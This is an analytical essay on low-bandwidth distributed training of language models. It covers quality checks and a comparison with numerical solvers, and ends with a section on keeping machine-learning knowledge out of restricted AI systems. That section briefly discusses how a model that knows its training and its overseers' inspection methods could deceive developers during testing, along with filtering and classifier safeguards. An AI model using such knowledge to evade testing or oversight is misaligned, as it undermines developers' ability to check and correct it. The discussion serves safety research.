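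Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, and came close to LLaMA-2-70B, which used about three quarters more. These results don't prove that SparseLoCo does no harm to quality. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and researchers have since learned to select better training text, which could have offset some harm from the algorithm. *Covenant-72B* acknowledges that the comparisons are "not fully controlled". A data-parallel run on the same text would settle the question, but it would take about as much compute as the original.

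### Runs on dedicated machines

*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 107 billion weights over 1 Gbit/s links. This was closer to a speed test than a full training run. It lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. The team used 160 GPUs in a cluster whose network they had artificially slowed.

The method combines local steps with low-rank compression and 4-bit rounding. It also applies each averaged outer gradient one round late, so workers can keep training while it is being sent. It processed 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times as many as data-parallel training over the same links. Even at that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take eight and a half years.

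The training loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for data-parallel training. Qi and colleagues call this difference "negligible", but it corresponds to a perplexity of 67 instead of 49. Most of the difference comes from compression, since the loss was 4.02 without compression and 4.15 without the delay.

Google's four-region run with 12 billion weights used real long-distance links, but its published results cover only speed.

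### How far internet training lags behind

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reported in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (29 December 2025) that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in five years or slightly more.

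Epoch AI doubts that internet runs can keep growing so fast, mainly because their organizers would struggle to collect enough chips. It expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle. It compares these runs with Folding@home, a volunteer protein-simulation project that at its peak could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of an earlier generation. The Bitcoin network's hardware is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI chips for a leading run. But few projects attract that much investment, and Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up with leading runs this decade.

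The estimate matters for policy because many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find the machines used for leading models. Thousands of small contributors are harder to find than a few huge data centres, which are easy to locate even if fibre connects them across a continent.

Covenant-72B was still training when Epoch AI made its estimate. The finished run used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but roughly a thousandth as much as Grok 4. If leading runs have continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest in December 2026 would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Large companies have meanwhile invested in private links. The networks between regions that Shilov reported on in November 2026 are meant for clusters of over 100,000 chips, while an average round of Covenant-72B had 17 contributing workers, most of which probably had eight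 GPUs each.

### A procedure for checking quality

A high share of time spent computing says nothing about whether the model has learned well. To find out, a team can use the following checks:

| Check | False conclusion it prevents | Symptom to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Tune a data-parallel baseline as carefully as the new method | The new method is as good, when the baseline merely had poor settings | The baseline's best learning rate or batch size is at the edge of the range tried, or comes from a different set-up |
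| Use equal tokens and compute | The algorithm caused an advantage that came from more text or more chips | The advantage disappears when both losses are plotted against compute |
| Train several sizes | A result from a small model holds for a large one | The gap grows or changes sign with size |
| Measure held-out loss | The model has learned more, when it has memorized its training text | Training loss falls while held-out loss rises |
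| Measure task scores | Similar loss means similar ability | One group of tasks is far below the baseline |
| Test again after fine-tuning | A good base model will make a good assistant | The loss levels off early in fine-tuning, or scores stay near guessing |

The first check matters because bad settings can do more harm than an approximating method. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models for many passes over the same billion tokens. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best held-out loss was 2.977 with a batch of 64 sequences and 3.124 with 512, even though Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes separately for each. A team that used 512 sequences for its data-parallel baseline could beat that baseline by 0.1 with DiLoCo and still have a worse model than data-parallel training can produce. Existing formulas for choosing the batch size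 would not have prevented this mistake, because they come from models that see each text only once and recommended batches about three to five times too large here.

Using more than one baseline can reduce the risk. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) compared a model with 1.1 billion weights against a weaker baseline and a stronger one. With 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo was still catching up with the stronger baseline late in training. A comparison with the weaker baseline alone would not have shown this.

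Competing methods need careful tuning too. Qi and colleagues compared their method with OpenDiLoCo on a model with 1.3 billion weights, and set both to the same total compression. For OpenDiLoCo, this meant exchanging every 500 steps in a run of only 4,000, so its outer momentum had just eight exchanges in which to build up. OpenDiLoCo's loss was 5.37, compared with 4.27 for their own method and 4.06 for data-parallel training. This shows that OpenDiLoCo does badly with so few exchanges, but not that it would do badly in a run of normal length.

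Comparisons at equal compute also make small differences in loss easier to interpret. Epoch AI used the results of Charles and colleagues to estimate that going from one worker to eight harms the model as much as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5, so a loss gap of 1 or 2 percent can represent a lot of computing. Extending the same trend to 10,000 workers gives a factor of 6, but this is only a rough guess because nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near that many workers.

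Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that its method, with eight workers, matched data-parallel training on ordinary models with 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. Mixture-of-experts models were a harder test, because training has to spread tokens evenly over the experts and each worker could balance only its own tokens. For one that uses 2.8 billion weights per token, the average text score was 67.9, compared with 68.4 for data-parallel training, and the average vision score was 55.1, compared with 54.9.

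Held-out loss and task scores each reveal problems that other measures do not. In Min's experiments, a batch of 16 sequences eventually gave a lower training loss than one of 64 but a higher held-out loss, so choosing by training loss alone would have meant picking the worse model. Task scores can also change for reasons unrelated to communication. Covenant-72B was trained on specially selected text in the final phase of pretraining, which improved its scores on harder tests and slightly lowered some on easier ones. A baseline therefore needs to be trained on the same text in the same order.

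### The dispute over fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on dialogues and worked problems to turn it into an assistant. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) found in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* that this further training can fail badly after pretraining with DiLoCo. They used nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot, to train a model with about 550 million weights on eight GPUs, each acting as one worker. The workers synchronized every 100 steps during pretraining.

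They compared a version that used data-parallel training throughout, one that used DiLoCo throughout, and a hybrid that used DiLoCo for pretraining and data-parallel training afterwards. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the last stage. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, nearly all with four choices. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval consists of programming tasks.

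| Test | Data-parallel | DiLoCo | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 43.6 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| MMLU | 33.0 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| HumanEval | 7.4 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

Both models pretrained with DiLoCo did no better than guessing on the two multiple-choice tests. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo causes irreversible damage. They hypothesize that the workers come to represent text differently while training separately, so averaging their weights produces a model that predicts the next token fairly well but adapts poorly. They did not measure the models' internal representations.

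The Google team got a very different result. They took models with 5 billion weights that had been through a trillion tokens of pretraining and gave them all the same fine-tuning:

| Test | Data-parallel | Decoupled DiLoCo | Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (many languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
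| HumanEval | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

No model's scores collapsed, but the methods were not equal on every test. Both Decoupled DiLoCo models scored about three points lower on MMLU-Pro. Their large advantage in mathematics is hard to interpret because their own math scores differed by almost seven points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between 22.0 and 22.6 is a single problem.

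The Google team's explanation is that the nanochat model was already worse before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning doesn't close such gaps. Acker and colleagues do report that DiLoCo's pretraining loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the baseline's. On CORE, a combined score for base models, DiLoCo got 0.179 and the baseline 0.207. Sarfi and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap in loss, with 2.87 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data-parallel training, using a model of similar size, eight workers and the same interval. In Google's experiment, by contrast, the models had nearly equal scores before fine-tuning.

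Several other differences could have contributed. Google's model was about nine times as large, and DiLoCo's disadvantage with eight workers tends to shrink as models grow. Google also exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps instead of every 100. It tuned its method at several scales, while Acker and colleagues took their interval and other settings from published work.

The higher pretraining loss still seems too small to explain the whole collapse. The nanochat base model kept most of its ability, and a slightly worse model should normally become a slightly worse assistant. A programming error in how the weights passed from one stage to the next could also have caused such a failure. To help separate these explanations, the team could take a data-parallel model from earlier in its pretraining, when its loss was as high as DiLoCo's final loss, and fine-tune it in the same way. If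 that model also fell to the level of guessing, the higher loss would be the cause, but if it did well, the cause would have to be DiLoCo or its software. Neither team reports such a test.

Covenant-72B provides some evidence against a general problem. After fine-tuning, it scored 67.4 on MMLU and 63.9 on GSM8K, far above guessing. K2's chat version scored higher on GSM8K (79.0) but lower on MATH, a set of harder problems (19.1, against 26.3 for Covenant-72B). The two models had different fine-tuning data, so these scores can't rule out a moderate loss of quality from SparseLoCo. But they show that a model trained with infrequent, heavily compressed exchanges can become a working assistant. Together with Google's test, this makes it likely that particular settings or a fault in the set-up caused the nanochat collapse, rather than infrequent exchange itself.

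### The knowledge these runs required

Engineers without experience of neural networks could build most of the communication system for a training run over the internet. They could also find problems such as the mismatch between Covenant-72B's message size and its stated link speeds, since finding it takes only multiplication and division. With the table of checks, they could do much of the quality testing too.

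Designing the comparison is harder because it requires knowing which settings the baseline needs, whether a loss gap of 0.3 is serious, and which extra run would distinguish between two possible explanations for a failure. Much of this knowledge comes from earlier training experiments.

Large runs also require decisions during training. Covenant-72B had fewer participants than planned, so the team held the inner learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to allow time to train on the remaining text. When the loss later stopped improving, they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped. They could not have inferred that change from the network measurements, and a team with a single run of this size can't test every alternative to completion before choosing one.

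## Which decisions need machine-learning knowledge, and how scientific computing compares

The table lists the main design decisions in a distributed run, the kind of knowledge that settled each one, and how researchers found the answer. "Experiment" means they had to train models, while "theory" covers proofs and simple calculations.

| Decision | Knowledge that settled it | Theory or experiment |
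|---|---|---|
| Whether communication is the bottleneck | Systems engineering | Theory: it follows from data size, bandwidth and step time |
| How to route the exchange and divide the model | Systems engineering | Theory, which comparing outputs can confirm |
| How to recover from failures | Systems engineering | Theory: mostly standard algorithms |
| Whether compression saves time | Systems engineering | Theory, plus timing the compressor |
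| How to correct compression errors | Numerical practice and optimization theory | A heuristic, with proofs four years later |
| Learning rate for late gradients | Optimization theory | Theory: the limit falls as staleness rises |
| How long workers train alone | All three kinds | Theory for some trends, experiment for the values |
| How long to wait for slow workers | Systems engineering and empirical machine learning | Theory for the spare time, experiment for the need to use it |
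| Batch size | Empirical machine learning | Experiment for each new kind of model |
| Whether workers should train alone at all | Empirical machine learning | Experiment, against guarantees that favoured other methods |
| Outer optimizer | Empirical machine learning | Experiment, with theory over two years later |
| Outer learning rate | Empirical machine learning | Experiment: it rises with the interval, unlike in noise-free theory |
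| Inner optimizer | Empirical machine learning | Experiment: the best one depends on the number of workers |
| How much of the outer gradient to send | Empirical machine learning | Experiment: sending less can give a better model |
| How to merge workers' changes | Empirical machine learning | Experiment, and some intuition |
| Whether the model is good enough | Empirical machine learning | Experiment |

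Ten of the 16 decisions depend at least partly on training experiments. Dividing the list differently would change this count, but the batch size and nearly every choice that alters the update would still need experiments. Some choices, such as the rule for weighting fast and slow workers in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, rest on neither theory nor a published comparison.

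This mixture of engineering, theory and trial and error may not be unique to machine learning. For decades, people who run physical simulations on supercomputers have accepted slower convergence in return for less communication, using methods that look much like local steps and asynchronous training.

### Solvers that synchronize once for several steps

Many simulations, for example of heat flow, come down to solving $Ax=b$, where $A$ is a large matrix consisting mostly of zeros and $x$ holds the unknown values, such as temperatures. If $A$ is symmetric and has only positive eigenvalues, the usual choice is the conjugate gradient method (CG), which starts from a guess and keeps improving it. The residual $r=b-Ax$ measures how badly the current guess fails the equations, and $p$ is the direction of the next step:

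$$\alpha=\frac{r\cdot r}{p\cdot Ap},\qquad x\leftarrow x+\alpha p,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=r-\alpha Ap,\qquad p\leftarrow r_{\text{new}}+\frac{r_{\text{new}}\cdot r_{\text{new}}}{r\cdot r}\,p$$

Each processor holds a part of every vector. To multiply by $A$, it usually needs only a few numbers from its neighbours, but a dot product such as $r\cdot r$ needs an all-reduce over the whole machine. Each message in the all-reduce contains a single number, so nearly all the waiting comes from latency, which more bandwidth would not reduce. On large machines, these waits can take up most of the running time, as Carson (2017) explains in *The Adaptive s-step Conjugate Gradient Method*.

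An s-step solver exchanges data once per $s$ iterations. During those iterations, every vector that CG produces is a combination of the following $2s+1$ vectors:

$$p,\;Ap,\;\dots,\;A^{s}p,\quad r,\;Ar,\;\dots,\;A^{s-1}r$$

The processors compute these vectors and use one all-reduce to get a small table of the dot products of every pair. All the dot products in the next $s$ iterations can be calculated from this table, so each processor can work out the steps by itself. With $s=4$, one all-reduce of 81 numbers replaces eight all-reduces of one number each.

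In exact arithmetic the solver takes the same steps as ordinary CG, so this is an exact method. But with a large $s$, rounding errors can ruin the result. Suppose a matrix keeps the first entry of a vector and halves the second. Starting from (1, 1), repeated multiplication gives (1, 0.5), (1, 0.25), (1, 0.125) and so on. After ten multiplications, each further one changes the vector's direction by less than a tenth of a degree. The solver relies on the small differences between these vectors, and rounding errors can be larger than those differences.

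Carson counted how many synchronizations different versions needed to reach a given residual on two small test problems:

| Version | 900 unknowns, residual 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 900 unknowns, residual 10⁻⁶ | 289 unknowns, residual 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CG | 52 | 34 | 12 |
| $s=4$ | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| $s=8$ | Failed | 5 | 2 |
| $s=10$ | Failed | 5 | 99 |
| Adaptive, $s$ up to 10 | 14 | 5 | 2 |

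The last column looks like a badly tuned training run: going from 8 to 10 steps per exchange raises the number of exchanges from 2 to 99. The adaptive version avoids this by using a bound on rounding errors. Let $\kappa(Y)$ be the condition number of the $2s+1$ vectors, which grows as they become harder to tell apart. The solver picks the largest $s$ for which

$$\kappa(Y)\le\frac{\varepsilon^*}{c\,\varepsilon\,\|r\|}$$

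where $\varepsilon^*$ is the accuracy the user wants, $\varepsilon$ is the computer's rounding error and $c$ is a constant. If $c=1$ and the target is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, the limit is about 300 when the residual is 1, and about 300 million when the residual has fallen to a millionth. On the 900-unknown problem, the solver therefore began with one step per exchange and ended with ten. *AutoLoCo* also lengthens its interval during a run, but by rules chosen through training experiments.

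Engineers can also predict when a given $s$ will save time. The saving in latency grows in proportion to $s-1$, while the extra arithmetic grows roughly as $s^2$. *Scalable s-step Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient with Chebyshev Basis and Gauss-Seidel Gram Solve* (D'Ambra, Bernaschi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the break-even point for 8 million unknowns per processor and a latency of one microsecond. Taking four steps per exchange saves time with 646 or more processors, while taking ten saves time only with about 142,000 or more. The model underestimates communication time, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

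D'Ambra and colleagues credit Mark Hoemmen and James Demmel with turning these solvers into a general theory of communication-avoiding methods. Hoemmen also discussed replacing the powers of $A$ with other polynomials that keep the vectors further apart, and D'Ambra and colleagues use Chebyshev polynomials. Related solvers have similar problems. Xu (2023), in *A numerically stable communication-avoiding s-step GMRES algorithm*, developed a solver that handles a wider class of matrices and adjusts its step size automatically to stay stable. Even hiding an all-reduce behind computation can affect accuracy if it requires reorganizing the solver, according to *Analyzing and improving maximal attainable accuracy in the communication hiding pipelined BiCGStab* (2018).

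### Iterations that do not wait

The processors running a solver can also work without waiting for one another. In a simple iterative method, each processor $i$ updates its own unknown by a rule $x_i\leftarrow f_i(x)$ that depends on the others' values. In the asynchronous version, it uses whatever values it has most recently received. Chazan and Miranker (1969) introduced this idea in *Chaotic relaxation*.

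For linear rules of the form $x\leftarrow Mx+c$, there is an exact condition for convergence when processors compute with out-of-date values (surveyed in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1991). Let $|M|$ be the matrix $M$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The asynchronous iteration converges for every pattern of delays if and only if all eigenvalues of $|M|$ are below 1 in magnitude, provided that every processor keeps updating and every old value eventually drops out of use. The synchronized version needs only the weaker condition that the eigenvalues of $M$ itself are below 1 in magnitude.

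Chazan and Miranker's condition is a special case of a contraction condition that also covers nonlinear rules. Let $x^*$ be the solution. The asynchronous iteration converges if there are positive numbers $w_i$ and a factor $a<1$ such that

$$\max_i\frac{|f_i(x)-x_i^*|}{w_i}\;\le\;a\,\max_i\frac{|x_i-x_i^*|}{w_i}$$

The proof starts with a box around the solution that contains the values. Any update that uses values from this box, however old, lands in a box smaller by the factor $a$. Once updates no longer use any values from outside the smaller box, they all land in a still smaller one, and so on.

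Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use an example with three weights to show that gradient descent can diverge when processors communicate too rarely. In one version of their example, the gradient for weight 1 is $1.5x_1+x_2+x_3$, and the others follow the same pattern. If all three weights start at 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each synchronized step multiplies them by 0.65, so they shrink to the minimum at zero. If each processor instead updates its own weight many times before receiving the others' values, each weight settles at −2/1.5, or −1.33, because the other two are held at 1. After the processors exchange values, the next round takes all three weights to 1.78, and the one after that takes them to −2.37.

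The contraction condition predicts this. Each row of $|M|$ adds up to 0.85 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.05, which here is also the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the 1.5 becomes 3, the sum falls to 0.9 and the iteration converges whatever the delays.

A low enough learning rate makes the first version converge only if the delays have a limit. The longest safe delay is roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate, as it is for stale gradients in training. Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986) proved that a large class of gradient methods, including ones with noisy gradients, still converges if the delays are not too long.

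Processors can save a lot of time by not waiting for each other's messages. Suppose an update takes one unit of time and a message takes nine, so synchronized processors complete one iteration every ten units. If each iteration reduces the error by 10 percent and the processors' values depend only weakly on one another, the asynchronous version can reduce the error by 10 percent every unit, ten times as fast. When the dependence is stronger, the asynchronous version needs more iterations than the synchronized one, which *Recent Developments in Iterative Methods for Reducing Synchronization* (2019) describes as the drawback of not waiting.

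Theory is less complete on speed than on convergence. Carson and Ma (2026), in *Asynchronous Jacobi and randomized Gauss–Seidel methods in shared and distributed memory*, note that most earlier results do not say how fast these methods converge. For a class of linear problems, they derived a bound on the rate in which the delay $\tau$ enters only as

$$\sqrt{\rho\tau}+\rho\tau$$

where $\rho$ measures how strongly the values that may be out of date affect one another. With full-size steps, this expression must stay below one half, so $\rho\tau$ must stay below about 0.13. On a standard heat-flow problem with a million unknowns in shared memory, $\rho$ is about two millionths. The bound therefore covers delays of up to about 67,000 single-value updates, or 7 percent of a full sweep through the unknowns. Chazan and Miranker's condition shows that the simple iteration for this problem converges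 with much longer delays, so this limit is cautious.

Momentum also causes difficulty in scientific computing. *Asynchronous Richardson iterations* (2020) studies a solver with a momentum term. For a problem where the method without momentum removes only 1 percent of the error per step, the best momentum for the synchronous version is about 0.75, but the theorem for the asynchronous version covers only values below 0.01. Larger values may still work, but users would have to test them.

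### The case for ordinary numerical analysis

These examples support the view that distributed training is ordinary numerical analysis applied to an unusual problem. In both fields, a designer chooses how many steps to take between exchanges of data, and the method can fail if there are too many. Delayed information also limits the step size and makes momentum risky in both fields. Error feedback has a counterpart in ordinary numerical programming.

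The need for experiments does not by itself distinguish machine learning from scientific computing, because solver designers also rely on trial and error. Carson's adaptive method needs an upper limit on $s$, which the user finds "by guessing, or offline auto-tuning". The theoretical value of the constant $c$ was often too cautious, so Carson replaced it with 1 on three test problems and with other values on two. D'Ambra and colleagues solve a small system of equations only approximately in each round, and they use a heuristic to decide how accurately to solve it. They showed by experiment that 30 passes were enough on a problem with 512 million unknowns.

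But if distributed training were only numerical analysis, numerical analysts should be able to predict its main results. They did not predict that local steps would work so well on language models, or that sending fewer entries could give a better model. Solvers can also be surprising. An asynchronous iteration can need fewer updates than a synchronized one, but Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis can explain this from the definition of the method, because it uses new values sooner. To explain SparseLoCo's result, researchers had to train models with and without momentum.

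### How the two fields check an answer

The clearer difference is in how people find out whether a method has worked. If $x^*$ is the true solution of $Ax=b$, then $A(x^*-x)=r$, and so

$$\frac{\|x^*-x\|}{\|x^*\|}\;\le\;\kappa(A)\,\frac{\|r\|}{\|b\|}$$

where $\kappa(A)$ is the condition number of the matrix. Carson's 900-unknown problem has a condition number of about 190, so a relative residual of one millionth means that the error is at most 0.02 percent. The user doesn't need to know the true solution or how the processors communicated. The residual that the solver keeps updating can drift away from the true one through rounding, but a single multiplication by $A$ gives the true value.

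Measuring a model's held-out loss is also fairly quick and doesn't depend on how the workers communicated. But a residual has a known target, zero, while nobody knows the lowest loss a given model could reach with a given amount of text and computing. Nothing in the SparseLoCo run that sent a quarter of the entries indicated that sending fewer would lower the loss, and researchers had to train another model to find out.

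A poor choice also has different consequences. If a solver converges slowly, the user can let it run until the residual is small enough, so the mistake makes the computation take longer. Training runs usually have a fixed budget of text and chips, so a mistake leads to a worse model.

Some solvers fit this contrast badly. The bound is weak when the condition number is large. One of Carson's test problems has only 27 unknowns but a condition number of 57 million. Ordinary CG took 76 iterations to reach a residual of 10⁻⁸, at which the bound still allows an error of 57 percent. Asynchronous solvers also make it harder to know when to stop, because no processor has all the current values. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis give an example in which one processor stops when its own value has almost settled, causing another to switch between two values forever.

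Nonlinear problems are harder still. Chemists use the self-consistent field iteration to calculate the arrangement of electrons in molecules. Whether its asynchronous version converges depends on the derivatives at the solution, as *Fault Tolerance of Accelerated Asynchronous Fixed-Point Iterations on Flexible Computing Infrastructure* (2026) explains, and the solution isn't known before the run.

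Simulations of air flow come closest to machine learning. Arumugam, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and scalability of asynchronous compressible flow solver for transitional flows*, used methods that relax synchronization in the mathematics itself, which makes them approximating methods. Earlier researchers had analysed these methods on simple equations. To show that the methods work in a practical program, Arumugam and colleagues simulated three flows, including the sensitive case of air becoming turbulent over a wing.

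Even so, these engineers know that all versions of the program should approximate the same solution of the same equations, so a large difference between versions means at least one is wrong. In training, a different result may be better, as it was for DiLoCo with a single worker.

Theory has sometimes been a good guide to training in advance, as when it predicted how staleness limits the learning rate. Foreman cites another example, a method called μP, which rescales parts of a network so that the best learning rate stays the same as its layers get wider. A team can then find the rate on a small model and use it on a large one. The method came from theory rather than from tuning large models, but the theory is about neural networks, so it is still machine-learning knowledge. The team also has to train the small model to find the rate, and test the large one afterwards.

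The claim that the two fields check methods differently is therefore stronger than the claim that they are the same, although for complicated simulations the difference is one of degree. A numerical analyst could propose many of the methods that reduce communication in training and rule out unstable ones, but choosing among the rest usually requires training models.

### Where practitioners draw the line

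Foreman's August 2026 lecture, part of Argonne's summer course on supercomputing, shows how people who run these systems divide the subject. Other speakers that day covered the basics of language models, ways of splitting a model over chips, and measuring a program's performance. Foreman spoke to people who knew supercomputing but might never have trained a large model, and covered batch sizes and optimizers alongside file systems, failures and checkpoints. One of Foreman's five closing lessons combined machine-learning and supercomputing knowledge, advising the audience to add forms of parallelism in order of difficulty and stay below the critical batch size.

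Foreman separates the two sides most clearly when testing. The team's exact before-and-after comparisons check only the software. The team checks the model with standard language tests, because a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has learned what the team wants.

Foreman also lists compiler settings, communication-library settings and optimizer stability among the things that have to be tuned again for each new machine or model, so systems engineers evidently depend on trial and error too. But they can time a new library setting in a short test, while short tests of an optimizer can mislead. A new optimizer called mano reached a lower loss than AdamW with a batch of 48 sequences (3.63 compared with 3.80), but a higher loss with 384 sequences (2.88 compared with 2.71).

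In short tests, mano seemed to have the safest range of learning rates, but in the actual runs of a model with 80 billion weights, it was the first optimizer to break down, at step 5. AdamW followed at step 9. A third optimizer, SophiaG, lasted until step 14, and its failed run used about 6,100 node-hours (one node-hour is one machine running for an hour). Foreman blames a numerical problem, the use of a 16-bit number format at this model's layer width, rather than poor tuning. An s-step solver with too large an $s$ also fails for numerical reasons. Part of the remedy, raising the learning rate slowly at the start and limiting the size of the gradients, came from experience with training.

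This is one lecture about training language models, so it naturally includes machine learning, and we can learn little from it about what other supercomputer users need to know. But even with an audience of experts in parallel computing, Foreman did not treat batch size, learning rate and optimizer as choices they could work out from the hardware.

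## Whether a restricted system could know distributed training but not machine learning

Foreman's audience knew supercomputers but still had to learn about batch sizes and optimizers. A restricted system would continue to lack what that audience lacked before the lecture, because its developers would have kept such knowledge out of its training. The developers would first have to decide which parts of distributed training to remove, and then make sure the system could not easily recover that knowledge.

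### What existing proposals leave out

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger proposes a STEM AI, a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its internal workings would be inspected for signs that it considers anything else. The proposal excludes knowledge of people so that the model will be worse at tricking them, but it allows machine learning, which is also a technical subject. Hubinger warns that such a model could still create models without these restrictions. Its inventions could also make advanced AI much easier to build without making it safer. Withholding machine learning as well would reduce both risks, although faster chips designed by the system would still help AI developers.

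*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, also covers only knowledge of people. One of its main arguments is about auditing. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and human judges like the design. If the system knows nothing about the judges, their approval is good evidence that the design works. If it has a detailed model of them, it may have found a design that merely looks good to them.

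A similar argument applies to knowledge of AI. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) lists what a model would need to know to deceive its developers during testing, including that it is a model in training, how SGD works, and how people inspect its internals. To keep models ignorant of themselves and their overseers, it proposes deleting the main AI alignment forums and the machine-learning papers on preprint servers, which it guesses contain about 80 percent of the relevant text. Stopping a model from improving itself might require different deletions, since a paper on outer learning rates could help a model improve itself but tells it little about how people will test it.

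In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted help with AI research without removing any knowledge from its model. It released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that detect requests on certain topics. One topic was the development of leading language models, including "distributed training infrastructure". Anthropic's apps passed such requests to an older model, and its programming interface refused them by default. The company said this help could speed up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker. In an earlier wording, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, it also said that recent models could speed up their own development. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic at first hid the restriction from users and made it visible after criticism. The company expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

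An advantage of blocking requests over removing knowledge is that a block can depend on the purpose of the request. A classifier could allow a question about all-reduce from a weather forecaster and block the same question from someone training a language model, whereas removing the knowledge would deny it to both.

### How well filtering works in other fields

Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model by training it further, which is called unlearning, but the effect is often shallow. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that retraining on a few examples can quickly bring the knowledge back. Leaving the subject out of the training text works better.

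In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8 percent of all documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the missing subject when the answer choices were hidden, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. The models also resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of the removed material, over ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand.

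Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide a closer parallel. They filtered medicine out of the training data while trying to keep the models' knowledge of biology, much as a restricted system should lose machine learning and keep optimization theory. They compared filtering out individual tokens with filtering out whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology.

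Separating distributed training from machine learning would need this kind of precision, because the material to keep and the material to remove often appear on the same page. Li and colleagues' PyTorch paper is mostly about an exact method, but it also discusses averaging weights. Even stray passages can matter, since Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from occasional phrases in English documents.

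Roland and colleagues stored each of four sensitive subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp) in separate modules of the network, which an operator can switch off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a subject's modules had nearly the same effect as leaving it out of training, and the loss of ability grew with model size. A developer could therefore give machine learning its own modules and switch them on only for trusted users. Lisp is the most similar of these subjects to distributed training, because the model had to lose one part of computing and keep the rest. But Lisp is easy to recognize by its syntax, while machine-learning text is harder to recognize because words such as gradient, momentum, batch and worker are also common in other texts.

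Some mislabelled text may be tolerable. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a related method that confines what a model learns about a subject to designated weights. The method gave a better balance between knowledge lost and knowledge kept than filtering did, and it worked well despite wrong labels, but it needed somewhat more computing. *DETER* (2026), from November, combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from medical text. It tested only medicine and models of up to about a billion weights, and according to the paper, the results may not hold for other subjects or larger models.

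Machine learning may well be harder to withhold from a system than medicine, because a system that knows mathematics and programming could derive part of machine learning and test the rest on a computer. A system that knows biology could not work out medicine the same way, since it cannot determine which drugs are safe by reasoning alone and cannot run clinical trials.

### Three places to draw the line

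Developers could keep the system's knowledge of exact methods and remove its knowledge of approximate ones. The system could then still calculate whether the network is the bottleneck, design a hierarchical all-reduce, split a model across chips, and check the result by comparing numbers. It would become slightly worse at ordinary computing, because rounding, error feedback and asynchronous iteration are also used outside machine learning, and a careless filter would remove those uses too. This boundary is the easiest to define because it depends only on whether a method changes the update.

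But it would offer little protection. An organization with fast links can train very large models with exact methods alone, so the system could still help the best-equipped developers. Writing about exact methods also contains a good deal of machine learning. For example, Foreman's advice on splitting a model across chips includes a warning about the critical batch size, and Marin's account of expert parallelism includes a change to the model's design.

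A second option is to keep the finished software and remove the research papers behind it. The system would lose little practical ability, since it could still install, run and repair training programs, as many cluster engineers do, but it would lose the background needed to recognize a bad result. In Google's test with chips of different speeds, the run that waited for only one worker had perfect goodput but a badly damaged model. A system that knew only the software would have had no reason to look further. However, the software and its manuals contain many of the papers' conclusions, which weakens this boundary.

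Removing everything about distributed training would be the most thorough restriction. The system would still know the all-reduce, because physical simulations also use it. But much of what engineers know about running 100,000 chips at once comes from training language models, including Meta's work on networks between buildings and on recovery from constant failures. An operator who wanted help with a modern data centre would not get that knowledge from the system.

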